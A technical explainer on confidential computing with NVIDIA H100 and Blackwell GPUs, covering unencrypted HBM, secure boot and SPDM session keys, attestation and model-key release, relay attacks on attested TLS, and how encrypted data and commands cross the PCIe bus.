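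The host chooses the setting before the GPU starts, so a dishonest operator could select devtools without telling the customer. According to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver version 580, when the setting is "on", the driver rejects all work until the customer or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready. In devtools, the GPU is marked as ready from the start, so a customer who skipped attestation could load a model onto it without seeing an error. Checking the attestation report would reveal the problem, because the report records the setting and the check fails in devtools.

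The operator cannot switch the GPU from confidential mode to devtools mode while keeping the weights in memory, because changing the setting requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory and keys. The PCIe windows stay blocked until the wipe is complete.

### Why the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted

A CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA considers HBM safe from common physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the GPU.

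Volos and colleagues made the same argument for Graviton in 2018, and added that a CPU's main memory is exposed because its signals cross the motherboard on copper tracks. They excluded one attack on HBM, in which the company that assembles the package hides a malicious chip between the GPU and its memory. A customer could not detect this by guarding the data centre, because the chip is inserted before the server arrives.

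Leaving HBM unencrypted preserves the memory bandwidth that limits decode. Volos and colleagues warned that encrypting GPU memory and checking it for tampering would reduce both bandwidth and capacity. AES-GCM typically adds a 16-byte tag to each message. As a rough estimate, if the H100 stored one tag for every 128 bytes of data, the tags would fill about 9 GB of its 80 GB, nearly all the space that the 70-billion-parameter model left for users' conversations. Reading the tags would also lower that model's maximum decode speed from 48 to about 43 tokens per second. Shorter tags would take less space and bandwidth but would be easier to forge. Encryption without tags would save the space but would not reliably detect changes to the data, including bits flipped by Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

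The physical argument is sound for most customers, but the stronger objection concerns software. A host that gets past the access checks on a CPU's memory should still find only ciphertext, whereas the same kind of flaw in an H100's firewall would expose plaintext weights and prompts. Because the H100 has no second layer behind its access controls, the undocumented registers are a concern even though there are few of them.

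### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Secondary sources are unreliable on whether the GPU encrypts its memory. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, an advertisement for its Blackwell servers, says that code and data "remain encrypted during computation". This cannot be literally true, because the arithmetic units need plaintext, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the GPU encrypts its HBM. Wang and Oswald write that even Hopper encrypts its memory, which contradicts NVIDIA's account of the H100.

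According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts the data that passes between the GPU and its external memory. This card uses separate memory chips on the circuit board instead of HBM. An attacker could reach the connections to these chips, so the argument for leaving HBM unencrypted does not apply. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, mentions encrypted transfers between the GPU and the virtual machine but no memory encryption.

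A later post, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, covers the B200 and the newer B300. It lists NVLink encryption and a signing key built into the chip among their protections, but again does not mention encrypted HBM. NVIDIA would probably advertise that feature if it had added it to its most expensive GPUs, so the B200 and B300 most likely leave their HBM unencrypted, as the H100 does. None of these documents states this outright, however. Anyone whose security depends on the answer should get it from NVIDIA in writing, and plan for unencrypted HBM until then.

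### One tenant per GPU

Graviton would have let several customers share one GPU, each with its own protected memory. NVIDIA planned something similar. Since the Ampere generation, its data-centre GPUs have supported Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own share of the arithmetic units, memory and cache. In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented a design that paired each part with its own confidential virtual machine and added hardware barriers between the parts.

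NVIDIA's product page for MIG advertises confidential computing with MIG on Hopper and Blackwell. But the combination "is not currently supported", according to a reply in the thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* on NVIDIA's developer forum. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper showed several tenants on one GPU and that the newer version omitted this example.

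Forum posts are weak evidence, but NVIDIA's technical documents support them. The 2025 white paper describes only "pass-through" modes, in which a virtual machine has exclusive use of one or more whole GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for confidential containers also covers only pass-through. For practical purposes, an operator cannot divide one GPU between confidential tenants. The hardware may be capable of it, but a buyer should not pay for it until NVIDIA lists it as a supported configuration. Even then it would need separate testing, because Gu and colleagues cite research that found weaknesses in the isolation between MIG partitions.

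Operators can divide a server among customers more easily than they can divide a single GPU. Since August 2025, NVIDIA's software has supported several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. Confidential containers, however, require all the server's GPUs to go to a single virtual machine, so the choice of software affects how many customers an operator can put on each server.

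The lack of sharing makes confidential GPUs expensive for small models. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 7 GB for its weights, but its owner has to rent all 80 GB of an H100. The owner can fill the GPU by serving many customers from one virtual machine. The hardware then protects the customers' data from the host, but only the software inside the virtual machine protects it from other customers.

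## Starting the GPU in confidential mode and proving it is genuine

The firewalls around GPU memory are useful only if the GPU has started in confidential mode with genuine firmware. The operator controls the start-up, and the medical company cannot watch it. Each component therefore checks the next as the GPU starts, and the GPU then produces a signed report that the company can check remotely.

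### Setting the mode

The server needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, along with compatible firmware, drivers and operating systems. When NVIDIA first released the feature for the H100, any AMD processor of the Milan or Genoa generation would do, but Intel offered TDX only to selected customers. By August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes covered both makers and gave these versions for a virtual machine with one GPU:

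| GPU | GPU firmware | Local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 96.00.D9.00 | 2.5.0 or later |
| B200 | 97.00.C5.00 | 2.6.0 or later |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 98.02.81.00.01 | 2.6.0 or later |

The host also needs Linux kernel 6.11 with an AMD processor, or a modified kernel 6.12 with an Intel one. These requirements change between releases, so whoever installs the system should check the release notes for the driver in use.

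An administrator switches on confidential mode with a command over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a small permanent memory on the card and applies it at the next reset. During that reset, the firmware wipes the GPU and sets up the firewall before turning on PCIe. The host then assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, and the driver inside that machine takes over.

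### The signed boot chain

A hostile host could try to load altered firmware onto the GPU. To prevent this, NVIDIA signs the firmware, and each stage of the start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it. Gu and colleagues take the order of the stages from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The first stage is an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that only some boards have. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts the chip, is next, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, and then SEC2. On boards with the Microchip controller, an attacker has to get past two checks of the FSP's firmware, one by the controller and one by permanent code inside the FSP.

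The GSP's firmware comes with the driver in two parts: a small loader and a much larger resource manager. The driver puts both in ordinary shared memory and sends the FSP the loader's address and signature. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, checks the copy, and lets it run. The loader then reserves GPU memory, copies in the resource manager, checks it, and starts it. The host can alter either part while it is in shared memory, but the altered copy will fail its check.

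Bundling the firmware with the driver lets NVIDIA fix a flaw in the GSP through a driver update. But an old driver comes with old firmware whose signature is still valid, so the signature alone does not show that the firmware is up to date.

The hand-off from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it. Blackwell's driver code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP, much as the FSP does on Hopper. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA is gradually moving early security duties to SEC2.

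### The handshake and the session keys

The driver and the GSP then agree on encryption keys using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The host carries all their messages, so the exchange must be safe against eavesdropping. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number, raises an agreed base to that power, and sends only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime.

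Suppose the base is 3, the prime is 17, the driver picks 6 and the GSP picks 7. The driver sends 15, the remainder when 3⁶ is divided by 17, and the GSP sends 11, the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 17. The driver computes 11⁶, the GSP computes 15⁷, and both get a remainder of 8 after dividing by 17. The host has seen 15 and 11 but neither secret number, and with numbers of realistic size it could not work out the result.

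The host could still impersonate the GPU and carry out its own exchange with the driver. The GPU's signature on its part of the exchange prevents this, because the signing key traces back to NVIDIA. From the shared result, the two sides derive 44 session keys on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
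| SEC2 | Work from applications (2), work from the driver (2), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Data entering and leaving GPU memory | 32 |

An H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each has separate keys for applications and the driver, and for data going to and from the GPU, so there are 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys. If an application leaked its keys, an attacker still could not read or forge the driver's transfers. Because each direction has its own key, the host also cannot record data going to the GPU and pass it off as a result coming back.

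Session keys need to be replaced periodically because each has a limited supply of initialisation vectors, and because an attacker who records enough traffic encrypted with one key has a slightly better chance of breaking it. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software could not replace the keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, the customer had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, and an application that used up its initialisation vectors would crash.

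The driver must stay loaded to preserve the session keys. On an ordinary GPU, the driver shuts the device down when no program is using it. In confidential mode, this would destroy the keys, and the GPU does not allow a second handshake until a reset has wiped its memory. The company would then have to load its weights and attest the GPU again. NVIDIA's background program, nvidia-persistenced, prevents this by keeping the driver loaded. It should start with the virtual machine.

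### From the chip's key to NVIDIA's root certificate

The driver now has a private channel to the GPU, but the customer still needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured. This evidence starts with a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture. Nobody can change the key afterwards. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key so that it can issue a certificate for the device. Customers cannot check whether NVIDIA also kept a copy of the private key.

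The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than with the device key itself. It derives the attestation key from a secret in the fuses and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The full chain has five certificates, listed here from the top: NVIDIA's root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. The last two come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root and build a convincing chain beneath it, so the verifier, the program that checks the evidence, replaces the supplied root with its own copy of NVIDIA's. It then checks the signatures from the device upwards.

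A certificate chain can still be valid after someone has stolen one of its keys, so the verifier checks each certificate with NVIDIA's online revocation service. If NVIDIA learns that an attacker has extracted a GPU's key, it can revoke that GPU's certificate, and the GPU will fail this check even though its signatures still verify.

Sources differ on which processor signs the report. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in their 2023 talk that the FSP signs it, whereas NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing so. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is correct for a customer checking a report, but the difference would matter if someone found a flaw in one of the processors, because customers would need to know whether the flaw exposed the signing key.

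### Checking the measurements

The verifier now requests the report and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU signs the nonce with the report, so the operator cannot present an old report from when the GPU was in a better state.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each holding a hash of some firmware or configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the original changes. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier downloads a reference integrity manifest for each, which is NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable values. It checks the manifests' signatures, again using its own copy of the root certificate, and compares every measurement with the acceptable values. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

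The verifier picks the manifests by the versions listed in the report. Old firmware with a known flaw can therefore match its own manifest, unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The medical company should set minimum versions in its own policy instead of relying on a match.

If every check passes, the customer's software can mark the GPU as ready. When the customer finishes, the host resets the GPU, which wipes it again. The mode setting survives the reset, so the next customer starts from the same point with a new handshake and a new report.

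### Local and remote verifiers

The customer can run the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA recommends as the primary method. The local verifier is open source, so a customer can read how it reaches its result. But because it is an ordinary program on the virtual machine, the hospitals can rely on its result only if the CPU's report shows that the operator has not replaced it.

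The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) runs outside the server and can check many GPU models without customers having to update their own verification software. The customer must authenticate the service and then trust NVIDIA's verdict.

Running the verifier locally removes the need to trust NVIDIA's online verdict, but the operator must still trust NVIDIA to issue the certificates, write the manifests and maintain the revocation list. The local verifier normally downloads manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA's servers each time, so an outage could stop new machines from starting. A site with no internet connection can keep local copies, but NVIDIA warns that these may be out of date, and the site might then accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has since revoked.

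### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

The virtual machine needs a separate report from the CPU because the GPU's report does not cover it. The two reports often go to different services. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs, used Intel's Trust Authority for the CPU and NRAS for the GPU.

The CPU and GPU reports can both be valid even if the two chips are not working together. A dishonest operator could send a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another, while the virtual machine uses a GPU with its protections off. The customer can rule this out in two ways.

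One approach is to put the GPU check in the software that the CPU measures. The CPU's report then shows that the virtual machine started with a particular driver and verifier. The verifier accepts a GPU only if it passes the check over the driver's own SPDM session.

The other uses the REPORT_DATA field in the CPU's report. Software in the virtual machine can put any short value there, and the CPU signs it without interpreting it. If the software puts in a hash of the GPU's report, anyone with both reports can recompute the hash and confirm that they belong together. The customer still has to check the software, because a dishonest program could put in the hash of another GPU's report.

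### Releasing the model key

The medical company can now make its weights useless on any machine that fails these checks. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by a company that sells such a system, describes a key broker, a server that stores decryption keys and runs in a confidential virtual machine itself. With a GPU included, the process would work as follows:

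1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the operator only the encrypted file. It gives the broker the key and a policy that lists the acceptable software and firmware.
2. The virtual machine starts, attests the GPU, and creates a new pair of public and private keys.
3. It puts a hash of the public key and the GPU's report in REPORT_DATA and asks the CPU for a signed report.
4. The broker checks the CPU's report, the GPU's report and the hash that joins them.
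5. If all three pass, the broker encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted channel.

An operator who copies the encrypted file cannot read it without the key. If the operator starts a different program, the measurements change and the broker does not release the key.

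Defining "the program" is difficult because the CPU normally measures only what is in the virtual machine at launch. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops packaged programs called containers on machines that are already running. According to Confidential AI, two groups of containers on the same machine have the same launch measurements even if they run different code, so a broker that relied on those measurements could give one customer's secret to another customer's container. The paper's system therefore also works out an identity for each workload. If the operator starts the approved container with different options, the broker withholds the key.

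### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report does not show that the approved program is trustworthy. NVIDIA also measures only the GPU registers that matter most for security, because measuring every register and all the memory would produce too much data, much of it changing in normal use. A match shows only that these registers had the correct settings at the time of the report. Because the GPU's state could change later, NVIDIA advises customers to attest regularly.

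The GPU's attestation report includes a certificate proving that NVIDIA made the device, but it does not show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's workshop. This matters because someone with physical access can forge the CPU's report, as *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on Intel TDX with a memory interposer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, so that a customer can check who operates a server as well as what software it runs. The customer then has to trust the organisation to keep attackers away from the hardware.

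### Relay attacks on attested TLS

A hospital may check a genuine report and still send its data to the wrong machine. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), a paper accepted by the computer security conference ESORICS, covers this problem in attested TLS, a way of adding an enclave's report to an ordinary secure web connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarised a story in The Register about the paper.

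A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client and the server carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the server then sends its certificate and signs the messages so far to prove that it holds the matching private key. Each side confirms that it has seen the same messages. They have the final keys that encrypt the user's data only after these steps. In the designs that Sardar and colleagues studied, the enclave sends its report during the handshake, before those keys exist.

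The report is useful only if something ties it to this particular connection. Designers put a value in REPORT_DATA for that purpose, and the study covered seven choices:

| Value in REPORT_DATA | Who used it |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's AI system, at first |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No user named |
| An "early exporter", which both sides compute from the client's first message | No user named |
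| The server's public key | No user named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No user named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard |

The researchers modelled the designs in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They required that whenever a client and the enclave both linked the same report to a secret, it had to be the same secret. They tested this for the Diffie–Hellman secret, the keys that protect the handshake, and the final keys for the user's data. All seven designs were open to relay attacks. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, a response from one of the affected developers, acknowledges that the existing products failed even the weakest of the three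 requirements.

The attack is simplest when the report contains only the client's random number. Suppose an attacker gets a hospital to connect to the attacker's server and send its number. The attacker forwards the number to the real enclave, receives a valid report containing it, and passes the report back to the hospital. The hospital sees that the report is genuine and recent, so it encrypts its patients' files for the attacker.

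Including the server's public key makes this harder, because the attacker must also sign the handshake with the matching private key. An attacker who has that key can get a report from the real enclave, run their own Diffie–Hellman exchange with the hospital, and sign it. A software flaw could leak the key, or the operator might have a copy because it supplied the key to the enclave. The key might also be guessable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a technical draft that follows up the paper, mentions a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success.

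Customers use attestation so that they need not rely on the server's private key alone. If one leaked key lets another machine pass as the enclave, the attestation report has added little to the connection's security. This is arguably not a new kind of failure, since a stolen private key would defeat ordinary TLS too, but it leaves customers relying on that key despite the attestation.

The best-documented case is Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves. The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and the attack as difficult and requiring local access to the machine. A hostile operator already has local access but would still have to get the key out of the enclave.

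In the draft, Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for attacks on enclave hardware and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because two of the best-known physical attacks on their list have no score and the scores do not measure how much of the industry uses a vulnerable design.

The relay attack differs from a diversion attack, which sends the client to another machine that can produce its own valid report, such as one the attacker can open up. A companion paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), examines diversion. Secondary accounts tend to merge the two attacks. SC Media describes the new finding mainly as diversion, and a Google Cloud forum post, *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, credits the relay attacks to the companion paper.

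Both attacks exploit the customer's connection to the virtual machine without breaking the SPDM session between the driver and the GPU. A broker that used a vulnerable form of attested TLS could also send the model key to an attacker, so this weakness matters as much to the medical company as to the hospitals.

### Replies and fixes

The researchers first told a vendor about the problem in October 2025. In July 2026, the consortium's prototype was declared vulnerable and its developers archived it, and the draft internet standard was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys, another enclave company, archived its handshake-based version in September and switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

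Oina and Miladinovic announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI's redesigned protocol ties the report to the keys that protect the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues, attestation during the handshake can achieve no more than this, because the final keys do not yet exist. The design must also be implemented correctly. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. According to one, its software could accept an AMD report whose REPORT_DATA was empty and which was therefore not tied to any connection.

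In September, the researchers' draft still listed Meta's system and Contrast as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reported the problem in Contrast only for versions before 1.16.0, which implies that 1.16.0 contains a fix.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. He is right that the research leaves the hardware and the signed reports intact. Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells enclave software, recommends attesting the enclave first, then giving it a secret and using that secret to set up the connection. He argues that an impostor could not pass attestation and so could never get the secret.

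That argument does not cover a genuine enclave on the attacker's own server, which would pass and receive the secret unless the policy also restricted which machines were acceptable. If the broker encrypts the secret with a public key from the enclave's report, as in the key-release process above, an attacker with the matching private key can read it. The approach is still sensible, but the enclave should create that key pair itself, use it once, and never let the private key leave its memory.

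Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake. Both ends can then derive an exporter value from the connection's secrets. The enclave puts this value in REPORT_DATA, and the client compares it with its own. In a relay attack, the hospital has one connection to the attacker and the attacker has another to the enclave. The two connections have different secrets, so the values do not match, even if the attacker has the server's private key. The client must not send anything confidential until this check has passed.

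Changing TLS software can be difficult. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that leaves that software unchanged. An observer program in the virtual machine watches the handshake and puts a hash of the server's Diffie–Hellman value (equivalent to the 11 in the earlier example) in the report. The client computes the same hash from the message it received. The server picks a new value for each connection, so a stolen certificate key would not be enough to relay the report.

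TLSLatch's value is public, however, and Sardar and colleagues maintain that only a shared secret can prevent relay attacks. TLSLatch instead relies on the approved operating system and TLS software to show that the value came from inside the enclave and to keep the matching secret there. *TEE Anchor* is less strict than either and treats binding to the server's certificate as robust. That holds only while the certificate's private key stays secret, an assumption the relay research was designed to test. For a new system, using a secret exporter value after the handshake is safer. TLSLatch may suit an existing service whose owner cannot change its TLS software.

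## Moving data and commands over an untrusted bus

After a GPU passes attestation, the host still controls the PCIe bus that connects it to the virtual machine. The medical company's weights have to cross this bus once, when the service starts, and the hospitals' records and the commands that start each piece of work cross it all day.

### The bounce buffer

GPUs normally fetch data by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes main memory without involving the CPU's cores. On a server with virtual machines, a unit called the IOMMU limits each device to addresses that the hypervisor has approved. This does not protect against the hypervisor itself, so TDX and SEV-SNP also let a device access a confidential virtual machine's memory only in pages marked as shared, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The other pages are private, and the GPU cannot read them even after it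 has passed attestation. This rule also limits the damage a malicious GPU could do.

The host can read and alter the shared pages because the CPU does not encrypt them with the virtual machine's key. NVIDIA's software uses some of them as a bounce buffer, which holds encrypted data in transit between the virtual machine and the GPU.

Suppose the medical company's program has loaded a block of weights into private memory. The program then calls a copy function in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. The CUDA driver encrypts the block on the CPU with AES-GCM, using one of the session keys from the start-up handshake, and puts the ciphertext and its authentication tag in the bounce buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches both over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the weights, and writes them to the compute protected region.

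To return a finished summary, the copy engine encrypts it with the key for outgoing data and writes it to the bounce buffer, and the driver checks and decrypts it in private memory. Confidential mode slows down programs that move a lot of data because the CPU does its part of this work in ordinary software, while the GPU uses dedicated hardware.

### Counters and replay

The counters that stop the host from replaying an old message also catch a missing one. If the host drops message 501 and delivers 502, the copy engine rejects 502 because its own counter is still at 501. The host can still interrupt traffic, but it can't reorder messages without being detected.

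Several channels, or streams of work, can use the same copy engine. Gu and colleagues found that these channels share the engine's keys, but each channel has its own counter for each direction. Two channels with the same key must therefore never use the same initialisation vector.

A repeat would be serious because of how AES-GCM encrypts data. It uses the key and the initialisation vector to compute a stream of bits that looks random, then flips the message's bits wherever the stream has a 1. If the stream is 1011 and the message is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. If the same stream encrypts a second message, 0011, the ciphertext is 1000. The two ciphertexts differ in the second and fourth bits, exactly where the messages differ, so the host can learn something about the messages by comparing the ciphertexts, without the key. Repeats can also help an attacker forge tags.

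### When the keys must change

Nertney and Mandakolathur say each key has 2⁹⁶ − 1 initialisation vectors, enough to last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. But NVIDIA warns that applications can crash when the vectors run out, which suggests that the usable counter is much shorter. The AES-GCM standard lets a designer reserve some of the 96 bits to identify the sender, leaving fewer to count messages.

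The other reason to change keys is the amount of data encrypted under each one. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and within one key's stream it never produces the same block twice. Truly random data occasionally would. An attacker who records a huge amount of traffic could use the absence of repeats to tell it from random bits. After *n* blocks, the usual estimate of the attacker's advantage over guessing is:

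advantage ≈ *n*² ÷ 2¹²⁹

A petabyte is about 6.25 × 10¹³ blocks, so the advantage is roughly 1 in 170 billion. Ten times as much data makes it a hundred times larger. Telling ciphertext from random bits also does not by itself let an attacker read it, so this poses little risk to most customers. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the documentation for its GPU management library, specifies a minimum and maximum attacker advantage for the threshold at which keys change.

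NVIDIA's documents disagree about where key replacement, or rotation, works. In the August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the software supports it automatically and that users can adjust the policy. The release notes from the same month list exceptions:

| Release | Configuration | Key rotation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, driver 550.54.15 | One H100 | No |
| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | One Hopper GPU | Apparently yes |
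| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | One B200 | No |
| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | No |
| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | Eight Hopper GPUs (Protected PCIe) | No |

The 2025 release notes imply that key rotation works on a single Hopper GPU but don't state it outright. They name the configurations that lack it and advise users to rotate keys often "in supported modes", and a single Hopper GPU is the only remaining configuration. The release notes are a better guide than the white paper because they are more specific and describe a particular driver.

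In the notes for the first general release, NVIDIA (2024) told customers to restart the virtual machine once they reached the limits of the AES-GCM standard. A busy service without key rotation should still schedule restarts, since a planned restart is easier to manage than a crash while the service is in use. Anyone using a driver newer than 580 should check its release notes first, because NVIDIA may have added key rotation since.

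### Why commands need protection too

If NVIDIA had encrypted the weights but left the commands in plaintext, the host could still change the destination of a copy, run programs in the wrong order, or remove the command that wipes a patient's record from memory.

On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes a list of commands, called a pushbuffer, in memory that both the driver and the GPU can access. It adds the list's address to a queue, advances a pointer to show there is new work, and writes to a register called the doorbell. The GPU fetches the list and runs it. The last command in the list increases a number called a semaphore, which the driver watches to find out when the work is done.

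In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the driver's private memory, and the driver can't write directly to the protected region. The host can access everything that passes between them. The driver can encrypt its commands, but a copy engine decrypts data only when it runs a command to do so, and that first command also has to reach the GPU safely.

The driver can send commands to the GPU through SEC2, the GPU's security processor, because SEC2 can check a signed command before running it. The signature is an HMAC, a tag that the driver computes from the command and a secret key it shares with SEC2. The host can read a signed command, but if it changes the command, the check fails.

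Gu and colleagues worked out the rest by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers. They traced the process for the unified-memory driver, which moves pages between CPU and GPU memory:

1. The driver writes a list of set-up commands in shared memory and signs it. The list is in plaintext, but it consists of standard commands with no secrets in them.
2. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the list. This creates 16 work-launch channels, enough for the largest number of jobs that the driver can submit at once. Their queues are inside the protected region, where the host cannot reach them.
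3. The set-up also gives each work-launch channel a fixed "decrypt" list. The GPU now has trusted commands of its own for decrypting other commands.
4. When the driver has a job, such as updating the GPU's page tables, it encrypts the job's commands. It also encrypts a short "run" list that will start them, and puts both in the bounce buffer.
5. The decrypt list brings the run list into the protected region and decrypts it. The run list then decrypts the job's commands and starts them on another copy engine.
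6. A companion channel moves the work-launch channel's pointer forward two places, past the two lists it has just used. The next job therefore begins with the decrypt list again.

The GPU encrypts the semaphores for these jobs before placing them in shared memory, so the host cannot read the driver's progress from them. After set-up, SEC2 is no longer involved in individual jobs. The arrangement is roundabout, but it lets NVIDIA protect the traffic while keeping the queues and pointers its older software used.

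### What changes for programmers

NVIDIA intends existing CUDA programs to run unchanged in confidential mode. Most of the differences come from the bounce buffer, and programmers are likely to notice the one involving pinned memory first.

An operating system can normally move a program's pages or write them to disk. Pinning a page keeps it in place so the GPU can read it by DMA at any time. Programmers use pinned memory because it is the fastest way to send data to a GPU. In a confidential virtual machine, the GPU cannot read private pages even if they are pinned, so programs cannot use `cudaHostRegister`, which pins memory they already have. They can still call `cudaMallocHost` or `cudaHostAlloc` to request new pinned memory, but CUDA treats it as unified memory, and a program that relied on pinning for speed may slow down without an error message.

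Unified memory gives the CPU and GPU a single set of addresses. A program allocates it with `cudaMallocManaged`, and the driver moves each page to whichever processor needs it. In confidential mode, the pages travel through the bounce buffer encrypted and with an authentication tag. Programs that use unified memory still work, but encryption adds time to each transfer, which slows programs that repeatedly move the same pages back and forth.

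The August 2025 release notes list many other restrictions. These are the ones most likely to affect AI software on a single GPU:

| Feature | Status in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Copies between CPU memory and CUDA arrays, a special layout used for images and textures | Not supported, because the data might need rearranging during the encrypted copy |
| Memory or synchronisation signals imported from outside CUDA, including from graphics software | Not supported |
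| GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly | Not supported |
| `cudaEventElapsedTime`, a common way to time GPU work | Not supported, but may return |
| Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU efficiently | Not supported, but may return |
| Programmatic Dependent Launch, which starts one GPU program before the last has finished | Runs, but without the expected overlap |
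| NVIDIA Performance Primitives, a library for image and signal processing | Might not work, because parts of it use pinned memory |

NVIDIA expects 11 of its own CUDA sample programs to fail, most of which deal with textures or images. A language-model server uses few of these features, so the medical company may not have to change anything. If its engineers have written their own GPU code, they should search it for the unsupported calls before renting a machine. They should also check whether their benchmarks rely on `cudaEventElapsedTime` for timing, because those that do will not work in confidential mode.

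The first general release also allowed at most 18 simultaneous CUDA contexts, the separate environments that programs open on a GPU. NVIDIA attributed this limit to a shortage of secure copy-engine channels. A service that starts a new process for every customer could have reached the limit quickly.

### Testing six paths on an H100

NVIDIA's documents describe the design but do not show whether all the traffic follows it. Gu and colleagues investigated this on a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s. They assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and tested two set-ups, one with driver version 550 and one with 570.

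They added monitoring code to the open-source drivers and recorded what passed between the drivers and the GPU. For closed software, they substituted a modified version of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses, and logged each call to it. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, which is where a hostile operator would be. This revealed six paths:

| Path | Protected | Visible to the host or open to interference |
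|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Headers, queue pointers and buffer addresses |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that depends on size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Jobs sent through work-launch channels | SEC2's queue, pointers and semaphores |
| Memory wiping | Commands cannot be altered | The commands can be read, and the semaphores forged |
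| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. Gu and colleagues logged these commands and identified them using the codes for 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit. Each command's contents were encrypted, but its header was not. If a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, the header shows this, and an observer can then infer the command's type with high accuracy.

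An attacker would first have to find the queues among many gigabytes of memory, which turned out to be easy. The driver keeps a table of 129 addresses that shows where each part of the queues is, and the table's first entry is its own address. A hostile host can check memory one 4,096-byte page at a time until it finds a page that begins with its own address, then use the other entries to locate the rest of the queues.

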